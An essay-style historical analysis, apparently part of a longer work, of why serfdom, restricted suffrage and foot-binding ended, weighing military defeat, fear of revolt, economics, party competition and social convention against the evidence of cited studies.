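Napoleon crushed the Prussian army at Jena in October 1806, and the peace of 1807 imposed an indemnity that left the state badly short of money. *The Prussian Reform Edict* (Center for History and New Media) presents the reforms that followed as a response to this defeat, pressed on the king by his ministers. On 9 October 1807 Frederick William III signed the October Edict (*The Prussian “October Edict” of 1807*, German History in Documents and Images). From that day nobody could become a serf. Peasants with hereditary or similarly secure holdings were freed at once, and the rest were to be freed on Martinmas (11 November) 1810.

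In the preamble the king appealed to "the imperative demands of justice", but most of his argument was economic. He said that restrictions on land and labour lowered the value of both and held back the recovery from the war. The edict also allowed nobles to go into trade and industry without losing their rank, and to mortgage entailed estates to make good their war losses.

Serfdom ended in law within three years, but the edict did not settle how peasants would come to own their farms. According to German History in Documents and Images, the government set the terms in further edicts between 1811 and 1816, and the process continued beyond the revolution of 1848, more than forty years after the original edict. Landlords often absorbed the holdings of peasants who had no hereditary right to them.

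### Russia after the Crimean War

Russian officials had discussed emancipation since the late eighteenth century. They had reason to be careful, because nobles had murdered Tsar Paul I in 1801. According to one account, the nobles acted partly out of anger at his decrees guaranteeing serfs a minimum of land. Between 1816 and 1819 the government freed the serfs of the Baltic provinces but gave them no land, so they had to work for their old lords as hired labourers. Alexander I considered a general emancipation in 1820 but did not carry it out.

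Russia lost the Crimean War of 1853 to 1856 to a coalition that included Britain and France. In 1856 the new tsar, Alexander II, told the nobles of Moscow that it was better to end serfdom "from above" than to wait for it to end "from below". His manifesto of February 1861 freed more than 20 million people, according to Zhuravskaya, Guriev and Markevich in *New Russian Economic History*.

The serfs paid nothing for their personal freedom, but they had to pay for most of the land. They could buy their houses and gardens. They and the landowner could also agree on a free plot of farmland a quarter of the maximum size. Otherwise, the landowner could sell them the fields, or keep the fields and let them farm there in return for rent or labour. If he sold, the state lent the peasants 80% of the price, which they repaid over 49 years. The whole village was responsible for the debt, and nobody could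 leave without paying off his share. Landowners who had mortgaged their estates to the state often had little reason to sell quickly, because they earned more from rents than they would save in interest. In 1881, twenty years after emancipation, about 15% of former serfs still had no contract and still owed obligations to their former owners, until a new law made the purchases compulsory.

### Whether defeat was the cause

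According to the argument from interstate competition, a ruler learns from defeat that his state has fallen behind, he blames an institution for the state's weakness, and the institution's defenders lose the prestige that used to protect them.

Russian history offers a rough test of the first two. Alexander I, whose armies had helped to defeat Napoleon, considered freeing the serfs but left most of them in serfdom. Alexander II inherited the Crimean War, which Russia lost, and freed the serfs within five years of the peace. Much else had changed in the forty years between, so the comparison is not conclusive, but it suggests that a Russian victory in Crimea would have delayed emancipation. The Prussian crown had freed the peasants on its own estates before it signed the edict, so defeat there probably extended and sped up a reform that was already under way.

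The evidence for the third step is much weaker. In 1810 the Prussian government announced that it would end the nobles' near-exemption from land tax. Conservatives blocked the plan, and large estates paid no realistic land tax until 1861, according to German History in Documents and Images' *The Prussian Finance Edict of 1810*. Russian nobles got the peasants' planned land allotments reduced in most of the fertile regions. In both countries, the defenders of serfdom could no longer save it after defeat, but they still had enough influence to make its end a heavy burden on the peasants.

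War does not reliably lead to liberal reform either. Zhuravskaya and colleagues report a study by the economist Christopher Hartwell of Russia's political institutions between 1788 and 1914, which found that foreign conflicts and large-scale unrest were, if anything, associated with more oppressive government. Hartwell's result concerns political institutions rather than serfdom, and it covers conflicts in general rather than lost wars. Even so, anyone who cites the 1861 emancipation as typical of war's effect on a state has to explain why the rest of the period looks different.

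### Fear of revolt

Finkel and colleagues put more weight on fear of the peasants. Alexander's private reactions to his advisers' reports suggest that he really expected a revolution. This explanation overlaps with the one based on military defeat, because the war had stirred up unrest. The army had conscripted more peasants, and others had left their villages because of a false rumour that men who joined the militia would be freed.

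Fear of revolt alone is a weaker explanation. Yemelyan Pugachev's revolt in the 1770s took a major military effort to put down, yet serfdom reached its height under Catherine the Great, the empress who defeated him. Prussian peasants posed little danger to the state. Finkel and colleagues attribute the reforms in Prussia and Austria-Hungary largely to the need to improve state finances.

Emancipation did not calm the countryside, though Alexander may have hoped it would. Finkel and colleagues coded 3,775 peasant disturbances between 1851 and 1871 from a chronicle compiled by Soviet historians. They compared landowners' peasants with peasants on state and royal land, whom the reform of 1861 did not directly affect. This design, called difference-in-differences, measures how much more the first group changed than the second, which cancels out anything that affected both groups equally.

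In 1861 and 1862, refusals to work, pay or accept the terms of freedom rose by 720% among landowners' peasants compared with the previous decade, or by more than eight per province each year. Refusals among other peasants did not change significantly. Theft and violence also rose, by about two incidents per province each year. The army used more than 80 regiments to restore order. After 1862 refusals fell to about a fifth below their level before emancipation, though disturbances were larger and more likely to bring in troops.

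The chronicle has obvious faults. Its compilers wanted to document class struggle, and the interior ministry began reporting on peasants more often in 1858. But the compilers were interested in all peasants, not just serfs. When Finkel and colleagues limited their data to 1858 to 1862, when reporting was already more frequent, their estimate fell by only about a fifth.

Of 387 disturbances over liberation among landowners' peasants, 350 were about its terms. The state had no proper national land register and too few officials to divide up the estates, so it let the landowners draft the charters that fixed each village's land and dues. By the start of 1863 about 73,000 charters were in force, and peasants had refused or failed to sign roughly half of them. In a later book, Finkel and Gehlbach generalise from this case that people treat a promised reform as a kind of contract, and may rebel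 when local elites with a stake in the old order fail to honour it.

### The economic case against serfdom

Serfdom may also have ended because it was inefficient. Markevich and Zhuravskaya (2018) find that it held farming back. They compared grain harvested per unit sown in 46 Russian provinces before and after abolition in 1861, and yields improved most where serfs had been most numerous. In an average province, where serfs made up 45% of the rural population, abolition raised grain productivity by 15.3%.

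Provinces with many serfs might have been catching up for some other reason. To check, Markevich and Zhuravskaya used Catherine the Great's confiscation of monastery lands in 1764. The state was less likely to give nobles these lands than other land, so provinces where monasteries had owned many serfs had fewer private serfs a century later, for reasons that had little to do with farming in the 1860s. Estimates based on this difference also showed a gain.

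Markevich and Zhuravskaya attribute the productivity gains from emancipation mainly to the ratchet effect. A landlord who saw his serfs produce more could demand more from them the next year, so they had good reason not to work too hard. Emancipation fixed the amount they owed. In provinces where landlords had already kept dues stable, emancipation brought no gain, as this explanation predicts.

The American Economic Association's *This land is my land* (2018) reports that abolition raised Russia's national income by 17.7% in the second half of the nineteenth century, and that men born to former serf families after emancipation were 0.78 centimetres taller than they would otherwise have been. The 2017 draft put the height gain at 1.35 centimetres, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Abolition also raised grain productivity, but the land settlement cancelled almost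 half of that gain. Most villages now held their land as a commune that could redistribute it among households, so a family had less reason to improve a field it might lose.

Serfdom had enriched landowners while making the country poorer for generations, so its inefficiency alone does not explain why it ended. Contemporaries could not easily measure the damage, and they disagreed about the benefits of emancipation even after it had happened. Economic reasoning clearly influenced the Prussian edict, but after Jena the government also faced an indemnity and a ruined countryside. It now urgently needed revenue, which gave rulers a reason to care about economic losses that others had been bearing.

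Officials' moral convictions explain the terms of emancipation better than its timing. Liberal officials in St Petersburg wanted the freed serfs to have land, and Alexander II rejected the kind of landless emancipation that Baltic peasants had received. Some reformers also romanticized the village commune and made it very hard for peasants to leave, with the economic results just described. But by 1861 the nobles had been free of their duty to serve the state for 99 years. If the injustice of letting them keep their serfs had been enough to move the government, it would probably have acted much sooner.

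### When competition strengthened serfdom

Rivalry with other states had helped create Russian serfdom. The historian Richard Hellie argued that Moscow needed cavalry against nomadic raiders but could not pay for it in cash, so it gave cavalrymen estates. These were useful only if the peasants stayed on them. The law code of 1649 made it a crime for peasants to leave.

Zhuravskaya and colleagues describe a test of this argument by the economists Andrea Matranga and Timur Natkhov, who worked out the nomads' best invasion routes from geography and used them to predict where Russia would have to fortify its frontier. In 1678 serfs were much more common along the predicted line than elsewhere, and so were estates of up to five peasant households, about enough to support one cavalryman. The economist Evsey Domar had earlier argued that landowners enserfed peasants because labour was scarce and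 free workers could have demanded high wages. Matranga and Natkhov found no link between scarce labour and serfdom at the district level, but this does not refute Domar, who was explaining why Russia as a whole adopted serfdom.

Peter the Great tightened the system further in the early eighteenth century, when he needed money and recruits for his wars. He made the peasants of each village jointly responsible for their taxes. If one of them ran away, his neighbours had to pay his share, so they had as much reason as the landlord to keep him there. Trade could also strengthen serfdom, because an eastern European landlord who could sell grain abroad gained more from each extra day of unpaid labour.

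The same pressure from rival states thus strengthened serfdom in the seventeenth century and helped to end it in the nineteenth. The effect depended on whether serfdom added to the state's power at the time, as it did while it supported the cavalry. After 1762 the state still collected taxes and recruits from the serfs, but it could no longer demand service from their owners in return, and by 1856 its army had lost to countries without serfs. This explanation could become circular, since anyone can call an institution a hindrance once a ruler has abolished it. But the release of the nobles in 1762 is separate evidence that the state's interest in serfdom had weakened. The timing also suggests that competition works slowly, since Russia kept serfdom for another century and won major wars with it before a defeat made its rulers reconsider.

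## The extension of the vote

Britain's prime minister, Earl Grey, opposed universal suffrage, but he told Parliament in 1831 that he was widening the vote "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Alexander II made the same argument about serfdom 25 years later, when he told the nobles of Moscow that it had better end from above than from below. Economists have since built a general theory of democracy on this idea, and Britain is its main test case. The theory explains less well why women in New Zealand and Britain won the vote without threatening a revolution, and why Black Americans in the South won it and then lost it for most of a century.

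### Britain's Reform Acts

The rules for electing the House of Commons hardly changed in the nearly two centuries before 1832. Many towns that sent members to Parliament had shrunk to villages, while most of the growing industrial cities had no members. In many seats a landowner effectively chose the member. Voters declared their choice in public until 1872, so landlords could see how their tenants voted.

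| Act | Main change | Share of adult men with the vote | Approximate share of all adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1832 | | 12% | 6% |
| 1832 | Better-off householders in towns, larger tenants in the counties | 17% | 9% |
| 1867 | Many working-class men in towns | 33% | 16% |
| 1884 | Similar rules for the countryside | 55% | 27% |
| 1918 | Nearly all men over 21, most women over 30 | Nearly all | Over three-quarters |
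| 1928 | Women on the same terms as men | Nearly all | Nearly all |

Up to 1884, the figures in the last column are roughly half the men's share, because women made up slightly more than half of adults and none could vote for Parliament.

The first Act could easily have failed. *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck 2015) describes five hurdles it had to clear. The first was the formation of a reforming Whig government in 1830, after a long run of Tory governments. In March 1831 the bill passed a vote in the Commons by 302 to 301. Grey then called an election, which became a referendum on reform, and won. The House of Lords still rejected the bill. In May 1832 Grey offered his resignation, riots broke out in the industrial towns, and the king promised to create enough new lords to pass the bill if the existing lords would not.

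Working men waited much longer for the vote. The Chartists began campaigning in 1838 for every man to have it, and they collected enormous petitions. Parliament extended the vote to the remaining working men in 1918, 80 years later.

### Why an elite might give away the vote

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that an elite that fears unrest may have to give the poor the vote because giving them money may not be enough. The poor can threaten a revolution only occasionally, when they are organised and the moment is right. Once the danger has passed, the elite has no reason to keep paying them, so the poor do not believe promises of future transfers. If they get the vote, they no longer depend on such promises because, as the majority, they can set taxes themselves even when there is no threat of revolution.

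As an invented example, suppose that 80% of people are poor and earn 10 a year each, while the rich earn 110, so the average is 30. The state can tax all incomes at up to 50% and share out the money equally. At that rate a poor person keeps 5 and receives 15, for a total of 20. A revolution would destroy 60% of the economy, leaving the rich with nothing and the poor with the rest, which comes to 15 a year each.

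Suppose a chance to revolt comes in one year out of 20 on average, and people value next year's income at 90% of this year's. If the elite pays the maximum whenever there is a threat and nothing otherwise, the poor get 20 this year and 10 in most later years. To them this is worth about the same as a steady income of 11.5, so they would rather revolt and have 15. With the vote they would have 20 every year and no reason to revolt. The rich would fall from 110 to 70, which is still far better than the nothing they would have after a revolt.

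Frequent threats change the result. When the poor can revolt in four years out of five, the same policy of paying only under threat is worth 18.2 to them, so the elite can keep power by paying. A well-organised working class may therefore be less likely to win the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, with the largest socialist party in Europe, introduced a welfare state while a Prussian oligarchy kept control of the government.

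Their main calculation leaves out the possibility that the poor take the money this year and wait for the elite to offer the vote at the next threat. With a threat every 20 years, waiting is worth 14.1 in the example, so the poor would still revolt. With a threat every 10 years, it is worth 15.7, and they would rather wait. The conclusion that a rare threat wins the vote at once therefore holds only if the threat is rare enough.

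Much of British history fits the theory. Years of rioting preceded the Act of 1832, and a riot in Hyde Park in July 1866 preceded the Act of 1867. In the quiet 1850s, several attempts at reform failed because most members of Parliament saw no need for it. But the Chartists led the largest working-class movement of the century and did not get the vote. Supporters of the theory can reply that the government never thought the Chartists could win. That may be true, but it needs evidence besides the government's refusal to give way, because otherwise no refusal could count against the theory.

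The model also does not fully match the Acts. In the model, giving the vote to some of the poor achieves nothing unless they become a majority of voters, because a minority could not secure future transfers. Yet more than four-fifths of British men still had no vote after 1832. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest adding a middle class to the model to account for gradual reform. This is reasonable, but it changes the explanation, because the government may then be buying off the poor's most useful allies rather than making a binding promise to the poor.

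### Reform without a threat

Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why did the elites extend the suffrage*, argue that part of the elite can gain from a wider vote even if nobody threatens it. When few people vote, a politician can win by promising favours to just over half of them. Suppose there are 100 voters and the government has 100 to spend. A candidate can offer 51 voters almost 2 each, which they would prefer to a sewer worth 1.5 to everyone. But favours are worth only 1 per voter on average, and nobody knows in advance who will get them, so the voters as a group would be better off with the sewer. If the electorate grows to 1,000 and the budget stays the same, each favour shrinks to about 0.2, while the sewer is still worth 1.5 to each person who uses it. Politicians then have to promise the sewer, so a voter who expected to lose out on favours would have had good reason to support reform.

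The argument suits nineteenth-century Britain, where crowded towns badly needed clean water and drains. It also explains, more easily than a theory based on fear, why many members of the old electorate wanted reform. But a wider vote did not always bring more public goods. An 1894 reform widened the vote for some English town councils, which then spent less on public goods than councils in towns that had become democratic earlier. Poorer voters also had to pay for the drains, and some evidently thought them too expensive.

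Another explanation is that parties widen the vote to win elections, a view that Aidt and Franck trace to the historian Gertrude Himmelfarb. The Whigs of 1832 expected the new property-owning voters to support them. In 1867 a Conservative minority government passed the Act after a more cautious Liberal bill had failed. The Conservatives hoped to take the credit, but they lost the election of 1868. Their defeat makes electoral gain less convincing as a simple explanation, though it does not refute it, since a party can miscalculate.

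These explanations overlap. A riot can persuade one member of Parliament that reform is urgent and give another, who already wanted it for party reasons, the chance to pass it. Separating the explanations requires comparing places that were alike except in how much unrest they had seen.

### The Swing riots

The Swing riots of 1830–31 began when farm labourers in Kent started destroying property in August 1830, and they spread across much of rural England. Most of the rioting took place between the elections of 1830 and 1831. Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. They then compared the count with the share of seats that the Whigs and their radical allies won there in 1831, allowing for earlier election results, patronage, occupations and population.

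Each additional riot nearby was associated with a rise of 0.47 percentage points in the Whig share. Across England that share rose from 42.9% to 56.6%, and Aidt and Franck calculate that the riots alone would have raised it to 48.1%. They call this about half of the increase, though 5.2 points out of 13.7 is closer to two-fifths. Riots 50 to 75 kilometres away made no measurable difference. Riots near a constituency also did not predict its result in the 1830 election, held before most of the riots, which suggests that rioters had not simply chosen places that already favoured the Whigs.

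Labourers might still have rioted most where voters were changing their minds for other reasons. The riots spread along the roads from the village of Sevenoaks in Kent. To deal with this problem, Aidt and Franck predicted the number of riots in each constituency from how many days' walk it was from Sevenoaks. The estimated effect then rose to 2.5 points per riot, enough to account for the whole Whig gain.

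The estimate grows fivefold when the method changes, so the smaller figure is safer. A later reanalysis attributes the gap to the method's assumption that every riot had the same effect everywhere, and concludes that the evidence does not show that fear of revolution influenced the voters. *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, by Aidt, Leon and colleagues, reports that credible threats also prompted reform in nineteenth-century Europe and in Africa, so the English result is not the only evidence for the effect.

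Even the smaller estimate supports the theory only in part. In the model, rioters force the elite to share power with them. The Act of 1832 gave the vote to householders and tenant farmers, some of whom had been the rioters' targets, but not to the landless labourers who had rioted. The riots seem to have persuaded some existing voters that it was dangerous to leave the political system alone.

### How women won the vote

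Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values and party rivalry probably mattered more in extending the vote to women than to poor men. Their model relies on a kind of leverage that women could not easily use, because they lived in the same households as the men who had the vote and few of them wanted to seize those men's property.

New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, before any other self-governing country. The campaign had begun in the mid-1880s, led by a temperance movement whose members wanted votes to restrict alcohol. Its 1893 petition carried nearly 32,000 signatures, from almost a quarter of the adult women of European descent. The premier, Richard Seddon, tried to stop the bill in the upper house by pressing one of his own party's members to change his vote. This annoyed two opponents of the bill so much that they voted for it, and it passed by 20 to 18. The campaign had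 taken only about eight years. The exact date depended heavily on chance, though a movement of that size would probably have won within a few more years.

In Britain the campaign took much longer. In 1866 women organised a petition to Parliament, and the next year the philosopher John Stuart Mill proposed to include women in the Reform Act. His proposal was defeated by 196 votes to 73. From 1912 to 1914, suffragettes in the most militant society smashed windows and set fire to empty buildings. The government imprisoned them and made no concessions. The suffragettes stopped their attacks when war broke out in August 1914.

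Parliament returned to women's suffrage because many soldiers had lost their right to vote by moving away from home, and the rules had to change before the next election. A conference of members from all parties proposed including some women, and in June 1917 the Commons agreed by 385 to 55. The Act of 1918 set the minimum voting age at 30 for women and 21 for most men, largely so that women would not outnumber men among the voters. Women got the vote at 21 in 1928. Counting from 1866, it took 52 years for some women to get the vote and 62 for women to get it on equal terms with men.

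In *Forging the Franchise* (2018), the political scientist Dawn Teele uses party competition and the organisation of suffrage movements to explain when women gained the vote. In her account, politicians give women the vote when they need new supporters and expect women to vote for them. A large suffrage movement makes this more likely, because it can help a party reach women and punish one that refuses. In Britain before the First World War, many Liberals feared that giving the vote only to propertied women would help the Conservatives. In 1912 the largest suffrage society, which was not militant, began to support Labour candidates against Liberals who opposed votes for women, so the Liberals could now lose seats by refusing.

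France had fought the same war as Britain, and its lower house voted for women's suffrage in 1919. But the Radicals, an anticlerical party that was strong in the Senate, believed that women would vote as their priests advised, and the Senate blocked the change. French women did not get the vote until 1944. The moral arguments were much the same in both countries, so the 26-year gap between them is hard to explain without the parties' different expectations of how women would vote.

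Teele's account fits the long delay in Britain better than the vote that ended it. A seven-to-one majority in a wartime coalition does not look like one party seizing an advantage. Many members said women's war work had changed their minds. Some may have meant it, while others needed a respectable reason to give up a position they could no longer defend, or feared the militants would start again after the war. The movement had in any case spent half a century making sure the question would come up whenever Parliament reopened the voting rules.

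### When the voters themselves decide

Swiss women had to persuade male voters to give them the vote in national elections. The change required a constitutional amendment, which needed the approval of a majority of voters, all of them men, and a majority of the cantons, the states that make up the federation. About two-thirds of voters rejected the change on 1 February 1959, and about two-thirds approved it on 7 February 1971.

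A politician who extends the vote can hope that the new voters will support him at the next election. A man voting in a referendum gets no such reward and gives up a little of his own influence. The Swiss procedure therefore removed the incentive that Teele thinks was decisive elsewhere. American referendums also support this explanation. Male voters in New York and three other eastern states rejected women's suffrage in 1915, though New York's accepted it in 1917.

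Swiss men changed their minds partly because they had seen women's suffrage work in some cantons. Vaud gave women the vote in cantonal elections on the same day that the national proposal was defeated, and Neuchâtel and Geneva soon followed. Foreign opinion also mattered. In 1968 the government considered signing the European Convention on Human Rights with an exemption because Swiss women could not vote nationally, and women's organisations protested so strongly that the issue returned to the national agenda.

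The Swiss campaign took 62 years from the founding of the first national suffrage association in 1909, as long as Britain's from 1866 to 1928. Switzerland was slower than this comparison suggests, because British campaigners had no large country to point to when they began, whereas by 1959 women could vote in nearly every other European democracy. The small canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden held out longest. Its men, who voted by raising their hands at an open-air assembly, refused again in April 1990. That November, the Federal Supreme Court ruled that women there already had the right under the national constitution. Men who benefited from the exclusion could thus delay its end for decades. Unlike the slaveholders of the American South, they eventually agreed to end it in most of the country, perhaps because they lost so little by sharing the vote.

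### The vote taken back in the American South

Acemoglu and Robinson assume that an elite cannot take the vote back once it has given it. Their model depends on this, since a vote that the elite can cancel is no safer than a promise of money. They argue that it is hard to shut people out again after they have formed parties. But France took the vote back in 1850, when new restrictions removed 2.8 million men from the electorate two years after a revolution. The southern states of the United States also took it back, more slowly and for much longer.

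In 1870 the Fifteenth Amendment barred states from denying the vote on account of race. General William Sherman had argued that the Union could not refuse the ballot to the Black men who had fought for it. Southern whites then used violence and intimidation to keep Black men from voting. Justice Elena Kagan's dissent in the Supreme Court case *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) describes the legal methods that followed. States introduced poll taxes, literacy tests, property requirements and examinations of "good character". None of these rules mentioned race, but local officials could apply them strictly to Black applicants and leniently to white ones. Louisiana had 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and 1,342 by 1904.

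The Amendment stayed in the Constitution, much as Brazil's ban on the slave trade remained law while slavers landed captives. In both cases, outsiders had pressed for the law, and the people who had to enforce it did not want it. Congress had the power to protect Black voters but did not use it for decades. Northern politicians had needed Black soldiers during the war and Black votes soon after it, but by the 1890s they could win national elections without those votes.

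Black registration began to recover only after the Second World War. Congress passed civil rights laws in 1957, 1960 and 1964 that let the federal government sue over discrimination in voting, but whenever a court struck down one device, a state could adopt another. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 followed the police attack on civil rights marchers at Selma, Alabama. Section 5 required places with a history of suppressing votes to get federal approval before changing their rules, so voters no longer bore the burden of going to court. Section 2 banned racial discrimination in voting nationwide. Within five years, almost as many Black people registered in six southern states as in the previous century. Legal reform in Louisiana had taken about 60 years to reverse a disfranchisement completed in less than ten.

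Once Black citizens were voting again, some legislatures tried to make their votes count for less, for example by dividing a Black community among several mostly white districts so that its preferred candidates would lose. In 1980 the Supreme Court held that challengers had to prove that such a scheme was intended to discriminate. Two years later, Congress amended Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act so that proof of a discriminatory result was enough.

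The Court has since narrowed the Act three times, as Bloomberg Government's *Justices Leave Little of Voting Rights Act Left After New Ruling* recounts. In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), it disabled the system of advance approval, reasoning that conditions in the South had changed dramatically. In *Brnovich v. Democratic National Committee* (2021), it made it harder to challenge rules about how people cast their ballots. According to Kagan, no such challenge under Section 2 has succeeded since. In *Allen v. Milligan* (2023), however, the Court upheld a challenge to Alabama's electoral map.

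A federal judge found that Louisiana, which has six congressional districts, probably needed a second one with a Black majority, and the state drew it. Other voters sued, and on 29 April 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Louisiana v. Callais* that the new district was unconstitutional because the state had drawn it on the basis of race. The Court also held that a map violates Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act only if the evidence strongly suggests intentional discrimination. Challengers must now show that voters divide by race in a way that party loyalty does not explain. They must also produce an alternative map, drawn without using race as a criterion, that meets the state's legitimate aims, including its political ones.

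Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the majority, argued that the Fifteenth Amendment bans only intentional discrimination, so Congress cannot use it to ban more. He also pointed to great social change in the South and to the overlap between race and party, which lets a party present a partisan complaint as a racial one. Kagan answered that this overlap makes the new test almost impossible to pass, because a legislature that breaks up a Black district can say it was targeting Democrats, and federal courts do not hear complaints about partisan maps. She accused the majority of bringing back the intent requirement that Congress had rejected in 1982.

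The ruling weakened Black southerners' protection against maps that make their votes ineffective, but it did not repeat the disfranchisement of the 1890s. Literacy tests and poll taxes remain illegal, and Black southerners can register and vote in large numbers. The old disfranchisement is still relevant because it too worked through rules that did not mention race, and because courts and Congress took so long to respond.

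Six southern states redrew their congressional maps after the decision and eliminated districts with Black or other minority majorities. In WashU's *Callais’ impact on voting rights extends beyond 2026 midterms* (2026), Travis Crum, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis who had filed a brief on the losing side of the case, says Republicans failed to make the gains they expected in four of the six states, partly because Black turnout was very high. He does not conclude that the ruling was harmless, because nobody knows whether turnout will stay so high, and the states will be far less constrained by Section 2 when they redraw their maps after the 2030 census.

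## Foot-binding and whaling: whether a substitute has to come first

European courts gave up torture after they gained new ways to punish suspects, and São Paulo's planters accepted abolition once Italian immigrants could pick their coffee. Such cases suggest a substitution hypothesis, which can take two forms. In the strong form, no society ends an exploitative practice until it has another way, at a similar or lower cost, to get what the practice supplied. In the weak form, an alternative makes a reversal more likely or brings it sooner, but a society can act without one.

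One clear case of a practice ending without a substitute refutes the strong form. Testing the weak form requires comparing places where the substitute arrived early with places where it arrived late. Neither form implies that a substitute is enough to end a practice, though people often claim this too. Some scholars credit factory cloth with ending foot-binding in China, and a popular story credits petroleum with saving the whales.

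### The collapse of foot-binding

Chinese mothers usually began binding a daughter's feet when she was between five and eight. They bent the four smaller toes under the sole and wrapped the foot tightly for years, so that it stayed about four inches long. *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (Mackie 1996) reports that infection and gangrene were common and that perhaps one girl in ten died. The custom spread from the imperial court in about the eleventh century to most of the population. A thirteenth-century Chinese scholar complained that small girls who had done nothing wrong were suffering for no purpose he could see.

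The Manchus, who conquered China in the seventeenth century and founded the Qing dynasty, did not bind feet and tried to stop their subjects from doing so. Cartwright (2017), in *Foot-Binding*, dates their first ban to 1645 and says the court issued a second in 1662 and withdrew it in 1668. Mackie describes a 1665 attempt that failed despite frightening penalties and an 1847 edict that also failed.

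Missionaries founded the first society against foot-binding in 1874, for their own converts. Western women started a national society in Shanghai in 1895, and Chinese reformers founded another in 1897 that eventually had 300,000 members. The imperial court banned foot-binding in 1898, soon repealed the ban, and issued a new edict against the practice in 1902. The new republic banned it in 1912.

The sociologist Sidney Gamble recorded the collapse of foot-binding in Tinghsien, a conservative rural area 125 miles south of Beijing. In Mackie's summary, the share of people there with bound feet fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and zero in 1919. These must be years of birth, as Big Think's *How to Change Society* reports them, because about half of the women and girls in Gamble's sample still had bound feet in 1929. Some northern villages continued binding feet until the late 1940s, so the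 lag in practice was about 75 years.

### A convention about marriage

Mackie's explanation starts from the reason Chinese parents gave for binding, that a girl needed bound feet to marry properly. Suppose, using invented figures, that a family values a good marriage for its daughter at 10 and healthy feet at 4. As long as no other family will accept an unbound bride, binding is worth 10 and not binding is worth 4. Every family therefore binds, though all would prefer the 14 they could have if everyone stopped together. A missionary reported in 1865 that some Chinese thought the custom useless but felt obliged to conform.

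Members of China's anti-foot-binding societies pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. A hundred families who make this pledge can marry their children to one another, so they can give up foot-binding without waiting for the rest of China. Mackie argues that a convention of this kind can resist criticism for centuries and then disappear in a generation. He compares it to driving on the left, which Swedes could give up in 1967 only because they all changed sides on the same morning.

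The pledges reached few people directly. Even 300,000 members were fewer than one in a thousand of China's population of about 450 million. The campaigners relied heavily on print and on meetings in cities, but most village women could not read. *Economic correlates of footbinding* (Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips, 2018) also reports that village women still believed bound feet led to a better marriage even as the practice ended. If they did, foot-binding ended without the change in expectations that Mackie's theory requires.

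The belief was mostly mistaken by the early twentieth century, when bound feet made no significant difference to most women's chances of marrying, or of marrying into a richer family. But unbound brides were becoming common then, so this is weak evidence about a girl's prospects in 1850, when nearly all her rivals had bound feet.

### National honour

In *The Honor Code*, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah attributes the reversal to national honour. Educated Chinese had long regarded bound feet as a sign of refinement. After a series of military defeats, reformers came to see them as a national disgrace, and in 1898 the reformer Kang Youwei told the emperor that nothing made foreigners ridicule China more. The dates fit this explanation fairly well. Japan defeated China in 1895, shortly before the reformers founded their society, and the edict of 1902 came soon after foreign armies occupied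 Beijing. As in Prussia and Russia, defeat made an old institution look like a cause of national weakness.

National honour explains why officials and students turned against foot-binding better than it explains why villagers did. *How moral progress happens* (2022), a forum post by rosehadshar, criticises Appiah for leaving out economic causes and treating the edicts as if they had ended the practice. Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips asked women whether they had heard of a ban when they were girls. Of those who answered, 67% had, but they were no less likely than the others to have had bound feet. Many families took off the bindings to avoid a fine and put them back later.

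That comparison could miss a real effect. A ban that officials enforced throughout a county would also have protected girls who had never heard of it. The statistical model adjusts for county and year of birth, so it would attribute much of that protection to those factors instead of the ban. In Japanese-ruled Taiwan, the share of adult women with bound feet fell from 68% in 1905 to 11% in 1920, according to *What led to the demise of foot binding*. A fall that large among adults in 15 years means that many grown women removed their bindings. The colonial government outlawed foot-binding in 1915, and enforcement of that ban is a more natural explanation than any change in the value of girls' work.

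### Girls' work and factory cloth

*Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017), by the anthropologists Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates, argues that foot-binding kept young girls sitting at dull, useful work. An eighty-year-old woman in Shaanxi told them that her mother bound her feet in a buckwheat field when she was seven, made her walk home, and then sat her down to spin. Other villagers brought her cotton and paid for the yarn with money or steamed bread. In Bossen and Gates's account, once cheap factory yarn and cloth reached the villages, the work lost its value and mothers stopped binding.

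Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates surveyed 1,943 elderly women, most of whom had bound feet, in 16 counties of eight provinces between 1991 and 2010, according to Lin Jiao's review of their book, *Bound Feet, Young Hands*. They also used Gates's earlier survey of nearly 5,000 women in Sichuan. They asked the women about their work as girls, their own feet and those of older women in their families. Girls who did handwork for income had 2.144 times the odds of having bound feet, so if half of the other girls had bound feet, 68% of these girls would. Foot-binding also lasted about five years longer among girls who earned money from textiles than among other girls.

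As rosehadshar notes, these figures don't control for other differences between the girls. Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips analysed largely the same data, covering 4,973 women in Sichuan and 2,710 in 11 other provinces, and controlled for county, birth year, wealth and education. Their results imply that commercial handwork raised the odds of binding by a factor of about 1.6. When they resampled the data 10,000 times to check this, the link remained strong in Sichuan but narrowly lost statistical significance in the other provinces.

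Other details in the same study fit the theory badly. Girls with bound feet did not spin more cotton per day than girls without. On average, mothers bound their daughters' feet at about five, but the girls who spun learned at about eleven. Some started earlier, and CNN (2017), reporting on Bossen and Gates's research, gives six or seven as the youngest age. Others may have begun with simpler tasks. Even so, an average gap of about six years is long if mothers bound their daughters' feet for the sake of this work.

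Paid work also cannot explain why families bound so many girls who earned nothing. Among girls who did no handwork for income, the share with bound feet did not fall below 90% until around 1925, about five years earlier than among girls who earned. Many of these girls made cloth for their own households, and cheap factory goods made that work less worthwhile too, but the small gap suggests that most families had another reason to bind.

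Jiao objects that Bossen and Gates left marriage out of their analysis and so cannot show that work mattered more than marriage. The spinner from Shaanxi illustrates the difficulty. Her mother, while binding her feet, told her that they were too big and that no family would want her as a bride.

### How to tell the explanations apart

More than one of these causes could have contributed. Fan and Wu (2023) find in *The Shaping of a Gender Norm* that foot-binding was more common where men had more chances to rise in society, which increased competition for husbands, and less common where losing women's labour cost more. However, their findings concern the spread of the practice, and its decline could have had different causes.

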